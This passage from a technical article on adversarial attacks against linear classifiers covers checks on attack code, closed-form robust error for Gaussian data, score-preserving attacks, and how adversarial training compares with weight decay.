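| Avoiding cross-entropy | DeepFool uses scores by default | AutoAttack includes a DLR attack |
| Default norm | Named in each gradient attack | L∞ for AutoAttack |

The TensorFlow version of the CleverHans library lets users replace the cross-entropy loss, but the PyTorch version does not. In the GitHub discussion *Torch implemantation of the fast gradient method*, a maintainer agreed that PyTorch users should be able to choose the loss too.

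Labels can distort the results too. If the user gives no labels, CleverHans uses the model's own predictions to avoid leaking the true label through the perturbation. With two classes, this pushes an initially misclassified input towards the correct class. The error after the attack can then understate the attack's success rate, unless the user counts only inputs that the classifier originally got right.

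The unit of ε also needs checking. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* defines ε as a proportion of the data range, and AI Village's photographs have pixel values between −1 and 1. A step of 0.8 on a range from 0 to 1 corresponds to 1.6 on a range from −1 to 1 and to 204 on a range from 0 to 255.

### Telling a software failure from a true one

For a linear classifier, the correct answer is available without running the attack. The tester can calculate the margin from the score and the weights, preferably in 64 bits. If ε is smaller than the margin, the failure is genuine, because range limits only take options away from the attacker. If ε is larger, the tester has to compare it with the shortest flip within the range. For the four-feature example, the possibilities are:

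| ε | Clipped L2 step | Best permitted perturbation | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fails | Fails | ε is below the margin of 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Fails | Fails | No flip within the range is shorter than 0.707 |
| 0.8 | Fails | Succeeds | Clipping wasted part of the step |
| 1.1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |

When an allowed perturbation would flip the prediction but the attack doesn't find it, the tester can measure the distance between the original and attacked inputs before and after clipping. A distance well below ε before clipping suggests that the gradient wasn't normalized, that a floor on the norm shrank the step, or that the gradient underflowed. If the distance drops only after clipping, the limits on pixel values shortened the step. A step of the right length can still point in the wrong direction, so with two classes it also helps to check that the step's cosine with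 −y·w is 1 before clipping.

Running the same input alone and in a large batch shows whether averaging affects the step. Multiplying or dividing all the weights and constants by 10 reveals problems with small gradients, since with two classes neither change should affect which inputs flip. With three or more classes, the tester should use the score differences for this check instead of the cross-entropy loss.

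The example with w = (3, 4) is a simple test for a new installation. With a margin of 2.4 and no range limits, a step of 2.3 should fail and a step of 2.5 should succeed. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 should not change either result. If the longer step then leaves the input unchanged, the code has lost the gradient.

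## Gaussian data: what share of points a given step flips

For some simple populations of inputs, a short formula gives the share that an L2 step of any length flips. For a given step length, this share depends only on how far the inputs lie from the boundary.

### Error as a function of the step size

With two classes, the L2 step flips a correctly classified input when ε exceeds the margin. To cover misclassified inputs as well, give every input a signed distance to the boundary, D = y·s/‖w‖₂. For a correctly classified input this is the margin, and for a misclassified one it is negative. The robust error counts every input whose signed distance is below ε:

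robust error at ε = P(D < ε)

The robust error at ε is the share of inputs whose signed distance from the boundary is below ε, so the curve of robust error against ε is the cumulative distribution function of the signed distances. At ε = 0 the curve equals the clean error, which is the share of inputs with a negative distance, and it never falls as ε grows. It is steepest where many inputs lie at about the same distance from the boundary.

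The robust error includes inputs that were already misclassified and correctly classified inputs that the attack flips, whose signed distance is between 0 and ε. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) describe this split for classifiers of any shape in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They also use the probability that some perturbation within the limit changes an input's prediction. That probability includes misclassified inputs that a perturbation could correct, so it is not the attack's success rate.

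### Two Gaussian classes

A popular model for studying attacks has two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. Class +1 has mean +μ, class −1 has mean −μ, and both have standard deviation τ in every direction. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) uses this model to study L∞ attacks.

An input is then x = yμ + τz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. If the boundary passes through the origin, so that b = 0, the signed distance is

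D = w·μ/‖w‖₂ + τ·y·(w·z)/‖w‖₂

The first term is the distance m from a class mean to the boundary, provided that each mean is on the correct side. The second term is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a spread of τ, because the noise has the same spread along every direction. D is therefore Gaussian with mean m and spread τ, which gives

robust error at ε = Φ((ε − m)/τ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below z. With m = 2 and τ = 1, the rounded results are:

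| Step size ε | Robust error | Newly flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 81.9% |

Increasing the step size ε from 0 to 0.5 adds 4.4 percentage points to the error, while increasing it from 1.5 to 2 adds 19. The error rises fastest at ε = m, where the step is long enough to move a class mean to the boundary. At ε = 1, perturbations can change the prediction for 15.7% of all inputs, including 2.1% of all inputs for which the change would correct a mistake.

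When ε > m, the classifier does worse under attack than one that always predicts the same class. Schmidt and colleagues note that such a constant classifier is always right on one of the two classes, so its robust error is 50% at any step size. Theoretical papers often exclude steps this long. For example, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) assumes that the attack is shorter than the distance from the origin to a class mean.

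For short steps, the newly flipped share grows roughly in proportion to ε. In the example, a step of 0.1 flips 0.6% of inputs and a step of 0.2 flips 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues show that for other data, the unavoidable harm from an attack can shrink more slowly than ε if the class probabilities are a rough enough function of the input. In one case their theorem covers, the worst-case harm is proportional to ε^0.75, so halving the step divides the harm by only about 1.7.

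Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, warns against assuming that results from this model carry over to real data. The formula can still be compared with measurements from the ten-digit classifier of Bhagoji and colleagues, which has a clean error of 8.5% and an error of 50% at an attack length of 0.16. Fitting a Gaussian curve to those two points gives m = 0.16 and τ = 0.117. The curve predicts errors of 88.5% at a length of 0.3 and 99.8% at 0.5, and the measured errors are 86.6% and 99.04%. The fit is surprisingly good, since there is no reason to expect the distance to the nearest of nine boundaries to be Gaussian.

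### The best classifier under attack

If the spread is the same in every direction, pointing the weight vector along μ makes m as large as possible and so gives the lowest robust error at every ε below ‖μ‖₂. A curved boundary would not help. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that for any classifier on such data, some linear classifier has clean and L2 robust errors that are no higher. An attack in effect expands the classifier's error region by ε in every direction. The proof uses the fact that, among regions with the same Gaussian probability, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability from this expansion.

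When the features have different spreads, the best classifier for clean data can be a poor one under attack. Suppose the class means are ±(2, 0.2) and the two features are independent, with spreads of 1 and 0.1. Each feature alone separates the classes equally well, because its mean is twice its spread. But an attacker can cancel the second mean with a step of only 0.2. The robust error is now

Φ((ε‖w‖₂ − w·μ) / √(w₁²τ₁² + w₂²τ₂²))

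where τ₁ and τ₂ are the spreads of the two features. Three weight vectors compare as follows:

| Weight vector | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), best on clean data | 0.23% | 77% |
| (1, 0), first feature only | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| (1, 0.42), best at ε = 0.5 | 1.9% | 6.2% |

The best weight for clean data is proportional to the feature's mean divided by its variance, so the feature with the smaller variance gets ten times the weight. Kumano gives the best weights under attack. For independent features, the same formula applies with a constant λ added to every variance. λ depends on ε and is about 0.30 here, which makes little difference to a variance of 1 but is about 30 times a variance of 0.01.

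*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) describes the same classifier as the best ordinary classifier for two classes whose means the attacker has already moved towards each other. In the example, the most damaging shift of length 0.5 moves the mean from (2, 0.2) to about (1.54, 0.006), which leaves almost no difference between the classes in the second feature. Robustness raises the clean error from 0.23% to 1.9%. More training data would not remove this increase, since the calculation already assumes the means and spreads are known exactly.

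Unequal class sizes can create a similar conflict even when all the spreads are equal. Zhang and colleagues credit this result to Dobriban and colleagues (2023). With m = 2, τ = 1 and 90% of inputs in one class, the best boundary for clean data lies 0.55 from the midpoint, towards the rarer class. At ε = 1, the best boundary lies 1.10 from the midpoint.

### When the class means are close together

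In the Gaussian model, m cannot exceed ‖μ‖₂, which is half the distance between the class means. Fawzi and colleagues proved a related limit in 2015 that does not require Gaussian data. They average the distance to the boundary over all inputs, including misclassified ones. If the classes are equally common, the boundary passes through the origin and no input is longer than M, then

average distance ≤ ½ · (distance between class means) + 2MR

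where R is the clean error. The signed distance leads to a short proof. Its average is the part of half the difference between the means that points along w, which is at most half the distance between them. The ordinary distance differs from the signed one only for misclassified inputs, where reversing the minus sign adds twice the distance. No input is farther than M from the boundary, so these inputs add at most 2MR to the average.

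An accurate linear classifier has a small R, so if the class means are close together, the average distance from the inputs to its boundary must also be small, however it was trained. At most half of the inputs can be farther from the boundary than twice this average, so an L2 step of that length gives a robust error of at least about 50%.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with images of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but not by the line's direction alone. For four-pixel images and a brightness shift of 0.05, the average distance from an image to this classifier's boundary is 0.1, exactly the limit. For a quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction, the average distance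 is 0.71, whatever the brightness shift.

On real images, the limit is informative only when the error is low. For the 4s and 5s from the random-noise test, scaled to length 1, half the distance between the class means was about 0.14, and the average distance to the boundary was 0.08. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the corresponding figures were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.39. But the classifier misclassified 14.5% of the training photographs, and the version of the theorem that allows a nonzero constant b has an error term of 4MR, which is 0.58 here. This makes the limit many times larger than the measured average distance.

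### Flips that leave the true score unchanged

The robust error includes flips where the perturbation also changes the true class. To exclude these, Vilucchio and colleagues also measure the error from consistent, or score-preserving, attacks, whose perturbations are perpendicular to the true weight vector, w*. They assume that the classifier's boundary and the true boundary both pass through the origin.

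Such a perturbation can affect the model's score only through w⊥, the part of w that is also perpendicular to w*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε‖w⊥‖₂. It can therefore reach the model's boundary exactly when

ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |s|

and a slightly longer one crosses it. If θ is the angle between w and w*, the length of w⊥ is ‖w‖₂·sin θ, so the attacker needs the ordinary distance divided by sin θ. At an angle of 30° the sine is 0.5, and the required step doubles.

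Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the model's weights are (0.87, 0.5), which have length 1 and make an angle of 30° with the true weights. The input (0.87, 0.5) has a model score of 1. An L2 step of length 1 moves it to the origin, where both scores are zero. An attacker who wants to keep the true score at 0.87 can change only the second feature. Reaching the model's boundary then requires lowering that feature by 2, from 0.5 to −1.5.

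The ordinary L2 step moves along w, so it changes the true score unless w is perpendicular to the true weight vector w*, in which case the model is no better than guessing. When the angle between w and w* is 30°, about 87% of the step's length is along w*. A more accurate model usually has a smaller angle, so the L2 step changes the true score more.

An attack can change an input's true score without changing its true class. An L2 step of 1.2 moves (0.87, 0.5) across both the true boundary and the model's, but it moves (3, −3.2) across only the model's. The second input's true score falls from 3 to 1.96, so its true class stays the same and the model's new prediction is wrong. Vilucchio and colleagues would not count this flip, because the true score has changed. Their measure is therefore a lower bound on the error from attacks that preserve the true class, and the ordinary robust error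 is an upper bound.

To calculate error rates, they take a single Gaussian cloud centred on the origin, which the true boundary divides into two classes. Under an L2 limit of ε, the error from score-preserving attacks equals the ordinary robust error at ε·sin θ. For an angle of 30° and features with a spread of 1, this gives:

| L2 limit ε | Ordinary robust error | Error with the true score unchanged |
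|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 28% |
| 1 | 69% | 42% |
| 2 | 95% | 69% |

More training data reduces both errors, but it reduces the score-preserving error faster because w turns towards w*. Vilucchio and colleagues calculated this for the case where the numbers of features and training examples grow at a fixed ratio, and simulations with 500 features agreed closely. Under their assumptions, the angle between w and w* never reaches zero at any finite ratio, so some score-preserving attacks always remain. The true weights can be recovered exactly in some other settings, for example when most of them are zero.

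### Why the same ε can be large or small

Vilucchio and colleagues find that for a fixed ε, nearly every input becomes vulnerable to a score-preserving attack as the number of features n grows, unless the model's weights align perfectly with the true ones. The result depends on how they scale the data. They give each feature a spread of 1/√n, which keeps the typical length of an input at about 1. The probability that an attacker can change the prediction without changing the true score is then

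2Φ(ε · √n · sin θ) − 1

If each feature instead keeps a spread of 1, the typical input has length √n and the factor √n disappears from the formula. For ε = 0.1 and an angle of 30°, the two choices give very different results:

| Number of features | Input length about 1 | Input length about √n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 4% |
| 784 | 84% | 4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 4% |

In the first case the inputs move closer to the boundary as the number of features grows, while the step stays the same length. These percentages include misclassified inputs that a perturbation could correct, so they are not error rates.

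Extra features that carry evidence about the class can even make a fixed step weaker, because each one moves the class means farther apart. In the two-class model, suppose every feature has a mean of 0.2 in one class, −0.2 in the other, and a spread of 1. With 100 features, the best classifier has m = 2, and a step of length 1 gives a robust error of 15.9%. With 400 features, m is 4, and the same step gives 0.13%.

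Researchers therefore scale ε with the data. Vilucchio and colleagues shrink the L2 limit in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of features, to match inputs of length about 1. In a classifier trained on as many examples as features, a score-preserving attack needed a length of about 1/√n to flip half of the labels. For 784 features, this is 0.036, or about 3.6% of the input's length. Kumano writes the limit as ε√n, so it grows with the number of features. Values of ε from the two papers must be converted to the same scale before they can be compared.

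Vilucchio and colleagues found that, under their scaling, L2 attacks caused more errors than L∞ attacks. The scaled limits allow an L2 step and a sign step of the same L2 length, so the difference comes from taking signs. For Gaussian weights, by their formulas, the sign step is about 80% as effective as the L2 step, which matches the cosine calculated for handwritten digits.

The direction of a model's errors also matters when the data vary more in some directions than in others. Vilucchio and colleagues compared classifiers at the same angle from the true weights, which pointed in the direction of greatest variance. A classifier was easier to attack if the rest of its weight lay in directions where the data barely varied, a weakness Bhagoji and colleagues' digit classifier shared. Simulations with 10,000 inputs and up to 1,024 features matched the formula.

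### More features than training examples

A model is often called overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. To study how overparameterisation affects attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues assume that hidden features determine the true class through a linear rule. The classifier sees noisy copies of these features, plus other features that contain only noise. The attacker changes the hidden features without changing the true score.

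As the number of observed features grew relative to the number of training examples, the ordinary robust error and the share of newly flipped inputs stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The total error under score-preserving attacks, which is the clean error plus the newly flipped share, fell because the clean error fell by more than the newly flipped share rose. Part of the reason may be that the noise in each copy shrinks in this model as the number of observed features grows.

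With extremely many features, both score-preserving trends eventually reverse, so the total error rises and the newly flipped share falls. Vilucchio and colleagues prove this for logistic regression trained and attacked under L2 limits. The curves that showed the original trends came from different classifiers, which were trained against L∞ perturbations.

The original trends also appeared in a small neural network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same kind of artificial data with 1,000 to 16,000 observed features. Because the network was not linear, Vilucchio and colleagues attacked it with 50 L2 steps from each of five starting points, under a total limit of 0.05. As the number of features grew, the ordinary robust error and the newly flipped share rose, while the total score-preserving error fell.

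They also ran tests based on MNIST 0s and 1s and on Fashion-MNIST images of sandals and ankle boots. The share of newly flipped points again rose with the number of features, but the total score-preserving error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. These tests were only partly realistic because the labels came from a linear classifier trained on randomly transformed images, and the attacks changed the transformed features instead of the pixels.

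## Training a classifier on the attacked points

An L2 step of size ε flips every correctly classified point closer to the boundary than ε, so a classifier resists the step better only if its boundary is farther from the data. Adversarial training is meant to find such a boundary by replacing each training point with its attacked version and recomputing the attack whenever the weights change. Weight decay, which penalizes the length of the weight vector, is a simpler alternative. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred adversarial training, but Galloway and colleagues later argued for weight decay.

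### A shifted loss

In terms of the signed distance D, which is positive for correctly classified points, the logistic loss on a clean point is log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂·D)). The L2 step lowers every D by ε, so the loss on the attacked point is

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · (D − ε)))

Training on attacked points is the same as training on clean points after subtracting ε from each point's signed distance to the decision boundary. With ε = 1, a point at a distance of 2.4 has the loss of a clean point at 1.4. A correctly classified point at 0.8 has the loss of a misclassified point at −0.2.

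Weight decay reduces ‖w‖₂. Shrinking w and b by the same factor leaves the boundary and each point's distance from it unchanged, so it cannot make any step fail. But during training, a smaller ‖w‖₂ gives distant points more influence on the boundary relative to nearby points. The slope of the loss with respect to the score has size σ(−‖w‖₂·D). With ‖w‖₂ = 5, this slope is about 250,000 times as large for a point at a distance of 0.5 as for a point at 3. With ‖w‖₂ = 0.5, it is only 2.4 times as large.

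Tanay and Griffin showed that when ‖w‖₂ is very large, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the average distance by which points lie on the wrong side, with correctly classified points counting as zero. They also showed that when ‖w‖₂ is very small, the loss is approximately log 2 − ½‖w‖₂ times the average signed distance, so training maximises that average. The best direction for w is then the difference between the class means. They trained support vector machines with 81 penalty strengths on each pair of MNIST digits. Strong penalties gave the largest average distance, and weak penalties gave the smallest training error. When the classes are equally common, the average signed distance does not depend on b, so a very strong penalty can also put the boundary in the wrong place. For 1s and 8s, the strongest penalty gave very high errors.

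For some data, weight decay and training on L2 steps produce the same boundaries. One example is the two Gaussian classes from the previous section, with means ±(2, 0.2) and spreads of 1 and 0.1. With unlimited data, setting the derivative of either training loss to zero shows that each weight is proportional to the feature's mean divided by the sum of its variance and a constant. Increasing the weight decay turns the weight vector from (1, 10), the best direction on clean data, towards (1, 0.1), the direction of the class means, passing through (1, 0.42), the best direction against a step of 0.5. Training on L2 steps of 0.5 finds this direction without a search over weight decay strengths.

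### Training on sign steps

A sign step lowers y·s by ε‖w‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₂, so the loss on the attacked point becomes

log(1 + exp(−y·s + ε‖w‖₁))

This is again a shift by ε, but in distances measured by the L∞ norm. The two kinds of training can prefer different boundaries, as a small dataset from Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, illustrates. It has two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and the boundary must pass through the origin. If training continues indefinitely, the results are:

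| Training | Direction of w | Smallest L2 distance | Smallest L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean points, or L2 steps shorter than 0.56 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sign steps of 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training on sign steps protects both points against any L∞ change below 0.5, but an L2 step of 0.53 flips both. The same L2 step flips neither point on the classifier trained on clean data.

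The missing label in the 2014 paper matters more for training than for the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues print the loss as log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b))), which Galloway and colleagues point out penalises the two classes asymmetrically. This expression equals the clean loss of a classifier whose constant is b − ε‖w‖₁. Training can cancel the extra term by raising b, so the printed formula gives no protection. Restoring the label prevents this cancellation.

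Goodfellow and colleagues also trained neural networks on attacks other than the sign step. One of these added the scaled gradient, which is closer to the L2 step. Training on these attacks improved the networks much less than training on the sign step did, perhaps because the attacks were easier to resist.

### Does the penalty fade?

L1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, and this penalty remains however good the classifier becomes. Adversarial training puts ε‖w‖₁ inside the logarithm, where its effect can disappear once the predictions are confident enough. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage of adversarial training and called weight decay the more "worst case" of the two. They added that the effect might not disappear, and that adversarial training would worsen underfitting in a classifier that already underfits its data.

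The L2 version makes the condition for fading exact. The effect of the penalty on the loss of one point is proportional to σ(−‖w‖₂·(D − ε)), a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, this number is:

| Length of w | Point at distance 1.5 | Point at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

As the weights grow, the penalty disappears for points farther from the boundary than ε and reaches full strength for points closer than ε.

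Galloway and colleagues objected in 2018 that the penalty fades only for confident correct predictions, which are possible on attacked points only when ε is small. With a larger ε, most of the data stays where the loss is nearly linear, and training behaves as if ε‖w‖₁ were added to the loss, as in L1 weight decay. They also warned that if the boundary is nearly perfect and ε exceeds a point's distance from it, the attacked point actually belongs to the other class. Training then teaches the classifier the wrong label for that point, and the problem gets worse as the classifier improves. They suggested reducing ε during training and setting it separately for each example.

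The attacked loss is a convex function of w and b. When the classes are equally common, its minimum is at w = 0 once an L2 ε reaches half the distance between the class means, so the classifier learns nothing. This exact minimum does not support their further suggestion that, with a large ε, the classifier might learn to prefer wrong predictions.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* settles much of the argument about fading. The result depends on the largest margin that any linear classifier can give to all the training points at once. If ε is smaller than this margin, training can push the attacked loss towards zero by increasing the norm of w indefinitely. If ε is larger, the loss has a minimum at a finite w, and training on attacked points is equivalent to clean training with an explicit penalty on the weights. The penalty is on ‖w‖₂ for L2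 steps and on ‖w‖₁ for sign steps.

The proof uses the exponential loss, exp(−y·s), which is close to the logistic loss for confident correct predictions. An L2 attack multiplies every point's exponential loss by the same factor, exp(ε‖w‖₂), so training on the attacked points is exactly equivalent to adding the penalty ε‖w‖₂ to the logarithm of the total loss. With the logistic loss, the equivalence is only approximate.

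A one-feature example has all three outcomes. Suppose class +1 has points at 1 and 3, and class −1 has points at −1 and −3. The largest achievable margin is 1, and half the distance between the class means is 2. Minimising the attacked logistic loss gives:

| ε | Distances after the shift | Best weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 2.5 | Grows without limit | Approaches 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
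| 2.5 | −1.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument applies in the first row and Galloway and colleagues' in the other two.

*Inductive Bias* proves that when ε is below the largest achievable margin, training on L2 steps approaches the same boundary as clean training, the one with the largest L2 margin. The benefit is limited to faster convergence. If ε is chosen to suit the number of training steps T, the error in the direction of w shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for clean training. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps when training on attacked points, while clean training needs the square of the original number, such as a million instead of a thousand. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) likewise finds that clean gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, whereas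 gradient descent on attacked points needs only polynomially many.

The newest theory, on sign steps, partly supports each side. Feng and Paudice prove that if the data remain separable under attack, gradient descent with any constant learning rate reaches the boundary with the largest margin under attack. On any such dataset the attacked loss falls towards zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. But for any training time T above a certain minimum, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the learning rate. On that dataset the loss keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues.

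Their difficult dataset is a single point with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than ε. The best weight for each small feature is zero, but gradient descent repeatedly overshoots it. Each error is small, but together they outweigh the progress on the large feature. This construction rules out a general guarantee, but it needs 16T⁴ small features for T training steps, or 16 trillion for 1,000 steps, so it is weak evidence about a classifier of 784-pixel digits.

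### The runs on 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues tested their argument on the logistic regression for handwritten 3s and 7s. They trained it for up to 50,000 steps on images altered by sign steps with an L∞ limit of 0.25. The weights always ended up nearly the same, whether they started from the class averages or from random values, and with or without a mild L2 penalty. The trained classifier's accuracy was about 96% on clean images and 71% after a sign step of 0.25.

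Adversarial training did well on this test. The classifier Galloway and colleagues preferred, trained with L2 weight decay starting from the class averages, had the same clean accuracy but only 41% accuracy after the sign step. They still considered the adversarially trained classifier a poor fit, because its weights did not look like digits and it failed against a different attack.

The few-pixel attack, which also worked against a strong L1 penalty, limits the number of pixels changed, known as the L0 norm. It quickly reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained on sign steps to chance or below. An ordinary classifier withstood the few-pixel attack but not the sign step, and the classifier with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both.

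A calculation shows how resistance to sign steps can create this weakness. Suppose two classifiers give an image the same score of 0.3, and in both the absolute weights add up to 1. The image is then 0.3 from either boundary in the L∞ norm, but the other distances depend on how the weight is spread:

| Weights | L∞ distance | L2 distance | Pixels to change by 1 for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of size 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 | 31 |
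| 5 weights of size 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |

Training on sign steps limits only the sum of the absolute weights, so it does not discourage the classifier from concentrating that sum in a few large weights. An L2 penalty does, because a few large weights have a larger L2 norm than many small ones with the same absolute sum.

Comparing 71% with 41% therefore partly compares the norms. Even after training, 29% of the test images were misclassified or within 0.25 of the boundary in the L∞ norm. If the training images were similar, ε was above the largest achievable margin, so the penalty could not fade and training on sign steps acted much like L1 weight decay. The earlier runs with L1 weight decay are consistent with this, because their accuracies after the sign step, 57% and 75%, lie on either side of 71%.

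Training failed when Galloway and colleagues raised ε to 0.5. They report this immediately after describing runs on L2-normalised gradients, but do not state which norm ε refers to. It was probably a limit on the change to each pixel, as in the clipped attack they had used before. They attribute the failure to overlap between the class averages, and an L2 step of length 0.5 is far too short to cause that overlap, given that Tanay and Griffin needed a length of 4.6 on the same digits.

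If 0.5 was the limit on the change to each pixel, no method of training could have succeeded. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the image halfway between any 3 and any 7 differs from each by at most 0.5 per pixel. Whichever class the classifier gives the halfway image, the attacker can use it against one of the two originals. If even one 3 withstands every such attack, all the 7s are vulnerable; otherwise all the 3s are. The robust error is therefore at least about 50%. The failure is good evidence that ε was too large for these images, but it is not evidence in favour of weight decay.

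Goodfellow and colleagues had much less evidence against weight decay. They trained maxout networks, a type of neural network, on all ten digits. Training on sign steps of 0.25 worked well, but an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the error on the training images above 5%, and smaller penalties did not help. Galloway and colleagues objected that this was a single result, and that the 2014 paper never reported weight decay on the logistic regression. Tanay and Griffin got better results with L2 weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network. Raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks then needed larger perturbations. In their experience, however, weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear.

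### Matching the penalty to the attack

Researchers have more recently studied which norm of the weights to penalise. The attack lowers the score by ε times the dual norm of w, which is ‖w‖₂ for L2 steps and ‖w‖₁ for sign steps. In their study of attacks that leave the true score unchanged, Vilucchio and colleagues find that the attacker's task is harder when the model's weights align better with the true ones, or when the part of the weights that the attacker can exploit is smaller. Training usually can't control the alignment directly, so they recommend penalising the dual norm, which is an upper bound on the size of the exploitable part. Like weight decay, this penalty helps only if it changes the direction of w.

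Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, derive the same recommendation from a bound on the difference between a classifier's robust error on new data and a measure of its errors on the attacked training data. One term in the bound is proportional to ε and to the largest dual norm that the penalty allows, so the choice of penalty should matter more as attacks get stronger. They caution that such bounds may be loose, and also calculate the errors exactly for Gaussian data with very many features.

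All the classifiers were trained on attacked points, so the comparison was between penalties added to adversarial training, each at its best strength. Against L∞ attacks, the L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty when ε was large and there were few training examples per feature. The calculations were checked against simulations with 1,000 features. With very little data, the share of correctly classified points that the attack could flip approached zero only under the L1 penalty.

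Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues also tried penalties on the sum of |wᵢ|ʳ, where r = 2 gives the L2 penalty and r = 1 the L1 penalty. With as many training examples as features, the best r fell smoothly from 2 towards 1 as ε grew, so neither standard penalty was best at intermediate values of ε.

The same principle held for attacks that can move an input farther in some directions than in others. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, had modelled how the shapes of the data and the attack interact, but only with an L2 penalty. When Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues added other penalties, the dual-norm penalty gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε.

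The matching penalty is ordinary L2 weight decay, as Galloway and colleagues recommended, for the L2 step and an L1 penalty for the sign step. The L1 penalty also did better than L2 weight decay in their own runs that started from random weights.

Training can combine a penalty with attacked points. When Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the best robust training, they tuned the training ε and the strength of L2 weight decay together. The training ε could differ from the ε of the attack that the classifier would later face.
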